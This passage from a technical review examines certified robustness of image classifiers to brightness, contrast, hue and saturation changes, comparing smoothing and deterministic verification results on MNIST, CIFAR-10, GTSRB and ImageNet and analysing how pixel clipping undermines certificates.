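The smallest σ here works best for brightness and the largest works best for contrast. If σ is too small, certification can fail completely. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for contrast changes of ±40% was 82.4% at σ = 0.3 and zero at σ = 0.2, although clean accuracy was 87.8% at both.

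The sudden drop probably comes from the sampling rather than from the network. Li and colleagues sample 100,000 votes for each certificate. Even if all the votes agree, they prove a vote share of only 99.993% at 99.9% confidence, which limits a brightness certificate to about 3.8σ. The limit for contrast is lower, because a contrast change also rescales the random brightness shifts used for smoothing.

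Li and colleagues also found that using a larger σ for smoothing than for training helped to certify wide ranges. For combined brightness and contrast changes on CIFAR-10, they trained with σ = 0.4 and smoothed with σ = 0.6. They did not tune the training closely, so better training could probably improve their results.

### Augmentation for deterministic verification

Mohapatra and colleagues directly tested colour augmentation without smoothing. They trained two traffic-sign networks of the same design on GTSRB, one on ordinary pictures and the other on ordinary and recoloured pictures. They measured the average certified range of each network after splitting. Hue is in units of 60 degrees.

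| Change | Certified: ordinary | Certified: augmented | Grid-search limit: ordinary | Grid-search limit: augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 2.310 | 2.407 | 2.388 | 2.474 |
| Saturation | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| Lightness | 0.332 | 0.362 | 0.365 | 0.398 |

Augmentation widened the certified range by 4% for hue, 5% for saturation and 9% for lightness. The grid-search limit rose by almost the same percentages, so the augmented network seems slightly more robust, but the proofs come no closer to its true limit.

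These networks had little room for improvement. The ordinary network's certificates already covered at least 91% of the range up to the grid-search limit, and no hue is more than 3 units from the original. The gains are also small enough that some of them could come from differences between training runs. A network that fails at much smaller colour changes might benefit more.

In a single pass without splitting, augmentation raised the certified saturation range by 13%, from 0.380 to 0.431, while the grid-search limit rose by only 5%. The bounds therefore became tighter relative to the limit, which hardly happened for hue and lightness.

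### Training against the bounds

Augmentation corrects mistakes on the images it generates, but it doesn't directly tighten a verifier's bounds. A stronger approach is to compute the bounds during training and adjust the network to improve them. Researchers have done this for lp balls for years, and *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) extended it to changes such as rotation and scaling.

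For each batch of training pictures, their method draws a random parameter α from the full range and takes a small interval around it, from α − ν to α + ν. It computes the interval of values that each pixel can take and pushes these intervals through the network. From the resulting bounds it builds a worst-case list of scores, f̂, with the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If "cat" is correct and scores between 2.0 and 3.5, while "truck" scores between 0.5 and 2.4, the list has 2.0 for cat and 2.4 for truck. Training then reduces

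κ·ℓ(f(φ(x, α)), y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(f̂, y).

Here y is the correct label, ℓ measures the error of a list of scores, and κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. Because α varies between batches, training gradually covers the whole range without processing every small interval for every image.

Their framework includes brightness and contrast changes with clipping, but the experiments focus on geometric changes. They note that the same formula could be used for changes in colour space. None of the works discussed here trains a network against bounds over hue, saturation or lightness.

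Computation time is unlikely to be the reason. For geometric changes, the slow step was computing the pixel intervals, and Yang, Laurel and colleagues had to design a verifier 60 to 42,600 times as fast as existing ones before they could use it in training. For brightness, the same step only requires adding and subtracting ν.

A more likely difficulty is that pixel intervals don't capture how pixels change together. With ν = 0.01, every pixel of a brightened picture can move independently by 0.01, so the training covers small l∞ balls along the brightness line instead of the line itself. The network must therefore withstand more changes than the colour shift produces, and certifying ±0.4 with intervals of this width would take 40 pieces. Linear bounds in the brightness parameter would exclude many of these extra changes. The training formula can use such bounds, although nobody seems to have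 tried this for colour.

Adversarial training, a simpler alternative, searches for a harmful colour change and trains the network on the result. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes such a search over hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. The training does not use a verifier's bounds, so the network can resist known attacks and still be hard to verify.

### Cancelling brightness and contrast

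Some colour changes can be removed before the network sees the picture. Let μ be the mean of all the values in a picture x, and s their standard deviation. The classifier subtracts μ from every value and divides by s. After a change to (1 + c)x + b, with 1 + c positive, the mean is (1 + c)μ + b and the standard deviation is (1 + c)s. The network therefore receives

((1 + c)x + b − (1 + c)μ − b) / ((1 + c)s) = (x − μ) / s,

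which is exactly what it receives for the original picture. Its label is the same at every brightness and every positive contrast factor.

Most training code instead normalises images with a mean and standard deviation computed once from the training set. These values don't change with the picture, so they don't cancel changes to it.

The proof fails when clipping changes any pixel values, because normalisation may then no longer cancel the brightness shift. For example, an image with the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 normalises to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A brightness shift of 0.5 would raise the last value to 1.1, but clipping reduces it to 1, and the four values then normalise to −1.61, 0.23, 0.23 and 1.15.

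A uniform picture also causes a problem, because its standard deviation s is zero. Programs often add a small constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the cancellation slightly inexact, especially for very low-contrast pictures. Normalisation also removes information in the overall brightness, such as whether a scene is in daylight.

For unclipped brightness and contrast, a normalised network with 70% clean accuracy also has 70% certified accuracy, however wide the range of changes. Li and colleagues certify these changes, but their comparison doesn't include a normalised network. One would be a useful baseline for smoothing, which has to give up some accuracy to certify a limited range.

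### Removing hue and saturation

Hue and saturation shifts in HSL cannot change the output of a classifier that receives only the HSL lightness of each pixel, because both leave lightness unchanged. This holds whether or not the saturation is clipped, and whatever the rule for grey pixels.

Ordinary greyscale conversion does not have this property. It usually takes a weighted average of about 30% red, 59% green and 11% blue. The orange pixel with red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2 becomes a grey of 0.50. Shifting its hue by 60 degrees before conversion gives a grey of 0.67.

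The classifier's input must also match the definition of saturation. Changing HSV saturation changes HSL lightness, so for HSV the classifier would need the value channel instead of lightness.

Discarding colour is costly when the label depends on it. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, tested this with red, green and blue MNIST digits. The classifier had to name both the digit and its colour, which made 30 classes, and some classes had far fewer training pictures than others. The results are averages over ten training runs:

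| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour-equivariant | 91.35% |
| Ordinary, colour input | 71.59% |
| Colour-equivariant, made invariant at the end | 29.43% |
| Ordinary, greyscale input | 24.19% |

A classifier that recognised every digit but had to guess the colour would score about 33%, so the last two results are close to the best that can be expected without colour. Random recolouring during training would cause the same problem, because it would give the network red digits labelled as blue.

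This test is designed to make colour essential, and most tasks depend on it less. Flower classification is an intermediate case. Lengyel and colleagues report that hue shifts sharply reduce an ordinary network's accuracy on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Greyscale input removes the sensitivity to hue, but also useful clues such as the purple-blue of monkshood.

### Networks that keep track of hue

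Colour-equivariant networks are designed to recognise the same shape in different colours without discarding colour. In the digit test, the first layer applied each filter in three versions, rotated in hue by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Shifting the picture's hue by 120 degrees reorders the three outputs without changing their values. Later layers preserve this arrangement, so what the network learns from red digits also helps with blue ones.

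Equivariance alone gives no certificate, because the final layer can still use the order of the outputs to distinguish red from blue. Taking the largest of the three outputs removes the order and makes the label invariant to hue shifts of 120 degrees. It also removes colour information, so accuracy fell to 29.43%.

Invariance to hue shifts in multiples of 120 degrees reduces the work of verification, although it does not guarantee the same prediction at the shifts in between. Suppose a verifier certifies an image for every hue shift from −60 to 60 degrees. Any other shift equals one in this range plus a multiple of 120 degrees, and adding that multiple does not change the network's output. The certificate therefore covers the whole colour wheel, although the verifier has checked only a third of it. Lengyel and colleagues do not make this argument or set out to certify their networks.

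The argument holds only if the invariance is exact, which is possible for shifts of 120 degrees because they only move the three values to different channels. Other angles are harder because Lengyel and colleagues represent a hue shift as a rotation around the line from black to white, which can produce invalid colours. For example, rotating pure red by 60 degrees gives red 0.67, green 0.67 and blue −0.33, whereas an HSL shift gives pure yellow. Bringing such colours back into the valid range makes the equivariance approximate.

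*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) avoids the invalid colours by transforming the input image instead of the filters. It reports that this reduces the equivariance error by more than a factor of 1,000, and it extends the approach to saturation and luminance. A proof that relied on invariance would still have to account for the remaining error.

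With three hue versions, 3-by-3 filters and the same number of channels, the design needs about four times as many multiplications and a third more parameters, according to Lengyel and colleagues' formulas. Its layers also produce three times as many outputs, so a verifier has more ReLUs to bound.

### When no certificate is needed

If the network receives exactly the same input for every parameter value in the range, its label cannot change, so no certificate is needed and certified accuracy equals clean accuracy. Smoothing with uniformly drawn hue shifts has a similar effect, apart from sampling error.

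A network whose only input is the normalised HSL lightness channel is invariant to all five colour changes, apart from the effects of clipping and rounding. Hue and saturation shifts leave lightness unchanged, brightness and lightness shifts add a constant to it, and a contrast change multiplies it by a positive factor. Normalisation removes both the constant and the factor, so without clipping or rounding the network needs no verifier for any of these changes.

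A network that discards colour and overall brightness cannot use them to predict the label. If this lowers accuracy too much, a developer can remove only the changes that carry no useful information and verify robustness to the rest. For example, a flower classifier could normalise brightness and contrast but still need a certificate for small hue shifts.

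## How large are the certified ranges on standard datasets?

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, verifiers have proved average hue ranges for ordinary networks of about 58 to 139 degrees in each direction, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier labels 70% of test pictures correctly and provably keeps those labels for every brightness shift up to ±40%. These results are not directly comparable, because the hue figures are average ranges and the brightness figure is the share of pictures certified at a fixed range.

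### Ranges proved for ordinary networks

The table below gives average certified ranges from two systems, Semantify-NN by Mohapatra and colleagues and VeeP by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen. All certificates are deterministic. The first number in each cell is the certified range, and the second is the average colour change at which a grid search found a failure.

| System and year | Dataset and network | Images | What the proof covers | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Lightness |
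|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantify-NN, 2019 | CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | Both directions, one rival class | – | 0.974 / 1.456 | 0.314 / 0.342 | 0.244 / 0.263 |
| Semantify-NN, 2019 | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 200 | Both directions, one rival class | – | 1.794 / 1.964 | 0.389 / 0.404 | 0.273 / 0.303 |
| Semantify-NN, 2019 | GTSRB, fully connected | 200 | Both directions, one rival class | – | 2.310 / 2.388 | 0.435 / 0.444 | 0.332 / 0.365 |
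| VeeP, 2022 | MNIST, fully connected | 50 | Increases only, all classes | 0.15 / 0.15 | – | – | – |
| VeeP, 2022 | MNIST, convolutional | 50 | Increases only, all classes | 0.61 / 0.61 | – | – | – |
| VeeP, 2022 | CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 50 | Increases only, all classes | 0.42 / 0.42 | 3.33 / 3.36 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.39 / 0.39 |
| VeeP, 2022 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10 | Increases only, all classes | 0.41 / 0.41 | – | 0.83 / 0.85 | – |
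| VeeP, 2022 | ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | 50 | Increases only, all classes | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.77 / 0.99 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| VeeP, 2022 | ImageNet, AlexNet | 10 | Increases only, all classes | 0.39 / 0.42 | – | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.30 / 0.32 |

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report each certified range as a percentage of the grid-search limit. The VeeP ranges here are that percentage multiplied by the average limit, so they are approximate.

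Semantify-NN measures hue in units of 60 degrees. Converted to degrees, its average hue certificates are 58 degrees for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 108 degrees for the convolutional one and 139 degrees for the traffic-sign network. The grid search found failures at 87, 118 and 143 degrees respectively. A certificate of 139 degrees in both directions covers about three quarters of the colour wheel, so the traffic-sign network must recognise most signs without relying on their exact colours.

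VeeP builds on Semantify-NN's colour layers, so its hue values are probably in the same unit. In that case, the average certificate reaches about 46 degrees for AlexNetTiny and about 200 degrees for ResNetTiny. The second value can exceed 180 degrees because VeeP moves around the colour wheel in only one direction.

### One rival class or all of them

The Semantify-NN averages are weaker than they look because Mohapatra and colleagues tested each picture against only one randomly chosen wrong class. For example, a certificate might show that the classifier won't mistake a cat for a truck within the range, but the classifier could still mistake it for a dog. A full certificate has to rule out all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and all 42 on GTSRB.

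The difference can be large. Suppose a classifier's label for a cat picture changes to "dog" at a hue shift of 0.5 units, and each of the other eight classes overtakes "cat" only at 2 units. A test against one random class gives 1.83 units on average, although the label changes at 0.5. The effect on the published averages is unknown. It depends on how often a picture has one close rival and many distant ones. This is common in CIFAR-10 (cats and dogs, cars and trucks) and in GTSRB, where several speed-limit signs differ only in their digits.

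The grid-search limits appear to use the same random classes, so the comparison between certificate and attack is still fair. It shows that the verifier was nearly as precise as possible on most of these networks. But both numbers would probably fall if the test included every class.

VeeP must prove that the predicted class beats all the others, so this problem does not affect it. However, its ranges cover only increases, which can make them larger. An image that keeps its label up to a saturation shift of +0.8 but loses it at −0.3 counts as 0.8 for VeeP and as 0.3 for Semantify-NN. This may explain part of the gap between VeeP's average saturation range of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and Semantify-NN's 0.31 and 0.39, although the networks also differ.

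### The network matters more than the verifier

Most certified ranges in the table are within 10% of the grid-search limit. When the two are this close, the certified range mainly measures how robust the network is. For example, VeeP certified nearly the whole range up to the first failure on both of its MNIST networks, but the average brightness range was 0.61 for the convolutional network and 0.15 for the fully connected one.

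The averages also limit the share of pictures that any method could certify. If pictures fail at an average brightness shift of 0.15, at most 30% can survive a shift of 0.5, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.15. No verifier could therefore certify more than 30% of the test pictures for that network at +0.5. By comparison, 96.6% of pictures survived attacks of up to ±0.5 on the undefended MNIST network that Li and colleagues used as a baseline.

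On ImageNet, AlexNetTiny fails at a brightness increase of 0.22 on average, so by the same calculation at most about 55% of its images could have a certificate for every increase up to 0.4. For the larger AlexNet, the average is 0.42, which is above 0.4, so the calculation gives no useful bound.

A large average range can sometimes imply a minimum share of certified pictures instead. Hue shifts beyond 3 units in either direction add nothing, because ±3 already covers the whole wheel. If no picture counts for more than 3 units, an average of 2.31 is possible only if at least 54% of the GTSRB pictures have a certificate for ±90 degrees. The guaranteed share is only 20% for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network and zero for the fully connected one. These shares again refer to a single random rival class.

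None of the averages measures the network's accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks label 60% to 70% of test pictures correctly, and their GTSRB networks 94% to 95%. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained to resist small pixel changes. Such training often makes networks easier to verify, so the results may not carry over to normally trained networks of the same size.

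### Brightness and contrast together

There are fewer deterministic results for brightness combined with contrast. The table gives the average ranges that VeeP certified when both parameters ran from zero to the same value.

| Dataset and network | Certified range for each parameter | Grid-search limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.13 | 0.134 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.55 | 0.56 |
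| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Mohapatra and colleagues report their results for combined brightness and contrast changes as a graph, with contrast changes of at most 1%, 3% or 5%. Li and colleagues calculated from Mohapatra's reported average that at most 74% of MNIST pictures could have a certificate for brightness shifts of ±50% with contrast changes of ±5%. We can infer from the 74% limit that the average certified brightness shift was about 0.37.

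DeepG has no row of its own because its published experiments test brightness and contrast only together with a geometric change. The only DeepG results for wide colour ranges come from Li and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline.

### Certified accuracy from smoothing

Li and colleagues' 2020 results are still the main reference for smoothing. They used 500 test images from each dataset, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. They used a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, both much deeper than the networks Mohapatra and colleagues tested. The columns for accuracy under attack give the lowest accuracy from three attacks.

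| Dataset | Parameter range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness ±50% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet | Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| MNIST | Brightness and contrast ±50% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
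| ImageNet | Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

For brightness changes alone, almost every image that survived the attacks also has a certificate. On ImageNet, 352 of the 500 images survived, and 350 of those are certified. On CIFAR-10, one surviving image lacks a certificate, and on MNIST every surviving image has one.

When contrast also varies, more pictures have neither a certificate nor a successful attack against them. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier labels 361 unaltered pictures correctly. The attacks changed the label of 19 of these, and 307 have a certificate, which leaves 35 undecided. On CIFAR-10, 17 are undecided, and on MNIST, 2.

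Smoothing also improves robustness more on ImageNet than on MNIST. The undefended MNIST network was already robust, so the certificate mostly confirms what an attack would suggest. On ImageNet, attacks that changed both brightness and contrast fooled the undefended network on every picture, while the smoothed classifier still classified at least 61.4% correctly. Most of the benefit on ImageNet is a real gain in robustness, which comes from the smoothing and the special training together.

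### How strong were the attacks?

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack reliably shows how conservative the certificates are only if the attacks are strong. A weak attack misses failures, which widens the gap and makes the certificates look more conservative than they are.

Li and colleagues used three attacks, each with up to 100 starting points per picture. The first draws colour parameters uniformly from the range. The second draws them more often from near the ends of the range, where failures seem more likely. The third starts from such a draw and improves it in ten steps. At each step it tries moving every parameter up or down by a tenth of the range and keeps the move that increases the classifier's error most.

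On the undefended ImageNet network, measured accuracy depended heavily on the number of starting points. Under brightness and contrast changes, accuracy fell to 20.8% with ten uniform random draws and to 1.2% with 100, so stopping at ten would have greatly overstated the network's robustness. The third attack reduced accuracy to 1.8% with ten starting points and to zero with 50.

The smoothed ImageNet classifier's accuracy under uniform draws, by contrast, fell from 70.4% with ten draws to 68.4% with 50, and stayed there with 100. Accuracy under the third attack was 68.4% at every number of starting points. More searching of the same kind would therefore probably find few failures among the 35 undecided pictures, which suggests that the gap comes mainly from loose certificates.

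The third attack, the most elaborate, was sometimes weaker than a simpler one. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, with brightness changes only, it left 50.8% of pictures correct, compared with 42.6% for draws weighted towards the ends of the range. Li and colleagues suggest that the third attack can fail because it maximises the size of the error rather than the chance of a wrong label. When only one parameter varies, a fine grid search would be a simpler and more reliable check.

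### Ranges wider than planned

Li and colleagues chose the smoothing noise and training for a particular range, usually ±40%, and also measured certified accuracy beyond it. In the contrast rows below, brightness can still vary by ±40%.

| Dataset and change | ±40% | ±45% | ±50% | Under attack at ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 82.4% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 85.4% |
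| ImageNet, brightness | 70.0% | 69.8% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, contrast | 61.4% | 55.8% | 45.0% | 67.6% |

Certified accuracy for brightness hardly changes as the range widens, because the smoothed classifier's correct predictions usually have a wide margin. On ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the random shifts, the brightness formula requires a vote share of 84% for ±40% and 89% for ±50%. Only two of the 350 certified pictures have a share between these values.

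In Li and colleagues' ImageNet result, certified accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.6%, according to the paper's detailed table. The main text mistakenly gives the fall as 70.4% to 70.0%, which are the table's figures for accuracy under attack. The mistake does not affect the conclusion.

For contrast changes, however, certified accuracy on ImageNet drops by 16 points between ±40% and ±50%, while accuracy under attack drops by less than one point. At ±50%, the method is inconclusive for 113 of the 500 pictures. The classifier seems to handle the stronger changes, so the proof limits the certified range. More smoothing noise would probably raise certified accuracy at ±50%, as it already does at ±40%.

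On MNIST, widening the brightness range from ±50% to ±60% left certified accuracy at 98.2%. Widening the contrast range by the same amount, with brightness held at ±50%, reduced certified accuracy from 97.6% to 96.2%.

### Brightness combined with rotation and scaling

Real pictures rarely differ in brightness alone, so Li and colleagues also certified brightness changes together with rotation or scaling. The table lists certified accuracy for each geometric change on its own and with an added brightness range.

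| Dataset and geometric change | Alone | With brightness | Added brightness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 70.2% | ±10% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 61.4% | ±20% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 54.2% | ±30% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 26.8% | ±20% |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 23.4% | ±30% |

Brightness changes reduce certified accuracy by 0.4 to 4.6 points. Most of the loss comes from the geometric change, because the smoothed classifiers for rotation and scaling are less accurate to begin with and the proof must also allow for errors from moving pixels to new positions.

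Adding brightness changes to a rotation attack reduces an undefended network's accuracy much more than a smoothed classifier's. On ImageNet, the undefended network classified 37.0% of images correctly under attacks using rotation alone, close to the smoothed classifier's 37.8%. When the attacks could also change brightness by up to 20%, accuracy fell to 21.2% for the undefended network and 36.8% for the smoothed classifier.

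### How the smoothing methods compare

Korzh and colleagues (2023) compared their method, General Lipschitz, with three others on 500 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 and 1,000 random draws per image. The other methods are TSS, by Li and colleagues; GSmooth, which uses a surrogate network; and the multiplicative method, by Muravev and Petiushko. A dash means the comparison has no result.

| Change | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS | Multiplicative | GSmooth |
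|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% | 68% | – | 67% |
| Contrast factor | 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 68% | 67% |
| Contrast and brightness | Both of the above | 62% | 59% | – | 62% |
| Gamma, darkening | 1 to 2 | 66% | – | 54% | – |
| Gamma, brightening | 0.5 to 1 | 66% | – | 61% | – |

The methods are practically equal for brightness and contrast, where a difference of one percentage point is five images. Li and colleagues report 70.0% for TSS on brightness and 61.4% on the combination, about two points above the values in this comparison. Repeating an experiment with different images, noise settings and sample sizes can therefore change the result as much as switching methods.

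The differences for gamma are larger. The multiplicative method certifies fewer images for darkening than for brightening, although both ranges extend by a factor of two. This is consistent with its certificates, which extend further towards brighter images. General Lipschitz does equally well in both directions.

Korzh and colleagues' results for changes with several parameters may be slightly too high. They calculate the share of pictures certified at each combination of parameters on a grid and report the lowest share, which can exceed the share certified over the whole range. Suppose two of ten pictures have no certificate at the darkest, high-contrast corner and two others have none at the brightest, low-contrast corner. The lowest share at any corner is 80%, but only six pictures have a certificate everywhere. In practice the same pictures probably fail at several corners, so the difference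 may be small.

Certified accuracy falls sharply when images can also shift horizontally or vertically. General Lipschitz certified 46% of images for brightness changes of ±0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels, compared with 2% for TSS. It certified 9% for contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2 combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels, and 6% for contrast, brightness and shifts of up to 15 pixels together.

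Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet pictures for brightness and contrast changes of ±20% combined with blur and shifts of up to 10 pixels, so the 6% is not a general limit for this kind of change. Their brightness and contrast ranges are the same as in the 6% result and their shifts are somewhat smaller, but they also included blur. Differences in training and smoothing noise probably explain much of the gap. Attacks left 47.4% of pictures correctly classified in Li and colleagues' test, so a better proof could certify up to about 15 percentage points more.

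### Is the comparison with DeepG fair?

Li and colleagues report that their method achieves a certified accuracy of 82.4% on CIFAR-10 for brightness and contrast changes of ±40%, compared with 0.0% for DeepG at ±30%. On MNIST, their method achieves 97.6% at ±50%, and DeepG achieves at most 0.4% at ±30%. Deterministic verification still has some use for wide colour ranges, despite DeepG's low accuracy in these tests.

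The test favoured DeepG in some ways. Its parameter ranges were narrower, and it had about 1,000 seconds per image, while the smoothing method averaged 45 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10 per MNIST image on a single mid-range graphics card.

The choice of networks, however, favours smoothing. Li and colleagues trained their own networks on pictures with strong brightness and contrast changes but ran DeepG on the networks released with its code. They attacked their own smoothed and undefended networks but report no attacks on DeepG's. If DeepG's networks mislabel most pictures somewhere within ±30%, no verifier could have done much better. This is quite possible, since the undefended CIFAR-10 network in the same study classified only 9.6% of pictures correctly at ±40%. Smoothing also needs suitable training. When Li and colleagues applied it to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, for a combination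 of changes that included brightness and contrast, certified accuracy was also zero.

VeeP used a more robust network and more computation to deterministically certify brightness and contrast increases averaging about 0.29 each on ResNetTiny. This range has only about a quarter of the area of DeepG's, which ran from −0.3 to 0.3 in both parameters, and verification took more than an hour per image on eight high-end graphics cards. Deterministic verification of wide two-parameter ranges is therefore possible on CIFAR-10 but far slower than smoothing.

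The comparison with Semantify-NN on MNIST is more careful. Li and colleagues could not run Semantify-NN because its code did not seem to be public at the time, so they calculated the highest certified accuracy consistent with its published average. This was at most 74% for contrast changes of up to ±5%, whereas the smoothing certificates cover changes of up to ±50%. But Semantify-NN's certificates include clipping and those of Li and colleagues do not, so the two sets of certificates do not cover exactly the same images.

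Li and colleagues describe their ImageNet result as an improvement from 0% to 61.4%, where 0% means that no earlier result existed. They did not run DeepG on ImageNet because it was too slow and needed too much memory.

A fairer test would start from the same trained network and use the same images, parameter range and clipping rule for each method. The comparison would still be unequal, because smoothing does not certify the network itself. A user who cannot replace an existing network therefore needs verification. Smoothing gives much larger guarantees for brightness and contrast on ImageNet if the user can retrain the network and run it many times for each prediction.

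Results that allow some failures, such as Zhang and colleagues' PRoA results, do not belong in the comparison, even where their percentages look slightly better than Li and colleagues'.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

No larger certified ranges for these colour changes seem to have appeared on the same datasets in 2025 or 2026. Recent verification work, such as Clip-and-Verify and veriFIRE, has mostly dealt with other problems.

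A better verifier would widen most of the deterministically certified ranges only slightly, because they are already close to the grid-search limit. The main exception is hue on AlexNetTiny and on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network. For the other colour changes, wider ranges will have to come mainly from more robust networks. The ImageNet results also need updating, since VeeP's largest ImageNet network is a version of AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Applying the same method to a modern network would require a much faster verifier.

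## Does a certificate hold for the images that cameras and editors produce?

The smoothing certificates for brightness and contrast cover images with pixel values above 1 or below 0, which no ordinary image file can hold. Cameras and editing software clip such values and round the rest to 256 levels. Light in a real scene also rarely changes by the same amount everywhere. How much of a certificate still holds depends on the change and the image.

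### A certified picture whose label changes

Li and colleagues leave clipping out of their formula to match most of the earlier methods in their comparison, but Mohapatra and colleagues include it. A small example shows how much this choice can matter. A picture has two pixels, x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.85, and a classifier chooses class A over class B when x₁ − x₂ − 0.02 is positive. Class A leads by 0.03.

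Without clipping, a brightness shift of 0.2 gives (1.1, 1.05), and the lead is still 0.03. With clipping, both pixels become 1, the lead falls to −0.02 and the label changes to B. A shift of 0.13 gives (1, 0.98) after clipping, and any larger shift changes the label.

Smoothing with unclipped random shifts does not reveal the problem, because every shift preserves A's lead and every vote goes to A. With a standard deviation of 0.4 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the certificate covers shifts up to about 1.5. Yet if the smoothed classifier receives the clipped picture (1, 1), every vote goes to B. The certificate is valid for unclipped pictures but fails for this one, which an editor would save after a shift less than a tenth as large as the certified shift.

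The brightness theorem doesn't apply because two clipped shifts in a row don't always equal a single shift by their sum. Brightening a picture with pixel values (0.9, 0.85) by 0.2 and then darkening it by 0.2 gives (0.8, 0.8) instead of the original values. Clipping sets both pixels to 1, and no later shift can restore the difference between them.

### Changes that never clip

The certificate needs no correction for some changes within Li and colleagues' ranges. The smoothed classifier can leave its own random changes unclipped, so the certificate holds whenever the editor's change keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. For example, a picture with values from 0.2 to 0.7 allows brightness shifts from −0.2 to 0.3. A picture that contains both pure black and pure white allows no brightness shift.

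Reducing the contrast is safer. If c is negative and b lies between 0 and −c, then (1 + c)x + b stays between 0 and 1 for every picture. These changes blend the picture with a uniform grey. Contrast sliders often do this when they reduce contrast, because they scale pixel values around mid-grey or the picture's mean instead of around black. An even, colourless haze has the same effect. A certificate for brightness and contrast changes of ±40% therefore holds, apart from rounding, for real pictures blended with up to 40% of any shade of grey. These blends make up one eighth of the certified parameter box.

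Increasing the contrast is different. With a factor of 1.4 around mid-grey, every value above 0.86 or below 0.14 clips.

Changing a camera's exposure is also close to changing contrast. A longer exposure multiplies the light, and image files store roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so doubling the light multiplies the stored values by about 1.37. Contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 therefore correspond to exposures from about 1.6 stops darker to 1.1 stops brighter, where one stop halves or doubles the light. Reducing the light causes no new clipping, so the certificate should cover darker exposures fairly well, although real cameras add noise in dark scenes and adjust their tone curves.

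### Can a certificate treat clipping as noise?

A clipped image equals the unclipped one plus a pixel perturbation that cancels the excess beyond the valid range. One possible way to handle clipping is therefore to smooth over both the colour parameter and pixel noise, as Muravev and Petiushko did for rounding after gamma correction.

In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) developed this approach for rotations and translations. Rotating an image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because software interpolates the pixel values each time. Fischer and colleagues bound the l2 size of this mismatch by a number E and use the pixel noise to make the classifier robust to it.

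To test the effect of ignoring the mismatch, they also calculated the certified range for 30 pictures from each dataset as if rotations combined exactly, then tried random rotations within it. On CIFAR-10, they found failures for 14 of the 30. Blackening the area outside a central circle reduced this to 10. When they also replaced each pair of rotations with the equivalent single rotation, they found none, so the mismatch was the cause.

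Fischer and colleagues use E values of 0.45 for MNIST, 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 0.95 to 1.35 for ImageNet, and they consider values up to about 2 manageable. A brightness shift of 0.4 pushes each of a white pixel's three values 0.4 above the limit, so the clipped part of just two white pixels has an l2 size of about 1. If 10% of the values in a picture are white, this size is 7 on CIFAR-10 and 49 on ImageNet. For a shift of only 0.01, an E of 1 would allow about 7% of the values in an ImageNet picture to be white. Treating clipping as noise can therefore work for slight changes or for pictures with almost no highlights, but not for brightness shifts of ±40% on ordinary photographs.

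Li and colleagues suggest another remedy, which they leave to interested readers: make the clipping thresholds extra parameters of the transformation. Brightening by 0.2 with clipping is the same as cutting off the original values at 0.8 and then adding 0.2:

min(x + 0.2, 1) = min(x, 0.8) + 0.2

The smoothed classifier would then draw random cut-offs as well as random shifts. Two such changes combine into one, and the lower cut-off takes effect. But Li and colleagues' definition of a resolvable transformation also requires different random parameters to remain different after the combination. Once a camera has cut off a picture at 0.8, every higher cut-off has the same effect, so this requirement is not met.

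A more general theorem in the same paper could still give a certificate, but only if the base classifier can recognise pictures with badly flattened highlights. When the classifier draws cut-offs for the original picture from a continuous distribution, it almost never draws exactly 0.8. We therefore can't tell from its votes on the original how it would classify pictures cut off at that value, and the proof has to assume that it gets them wrong. To certify a shift of 0.2, well over half of the random cut-offs would therefore need to be below 0.8.

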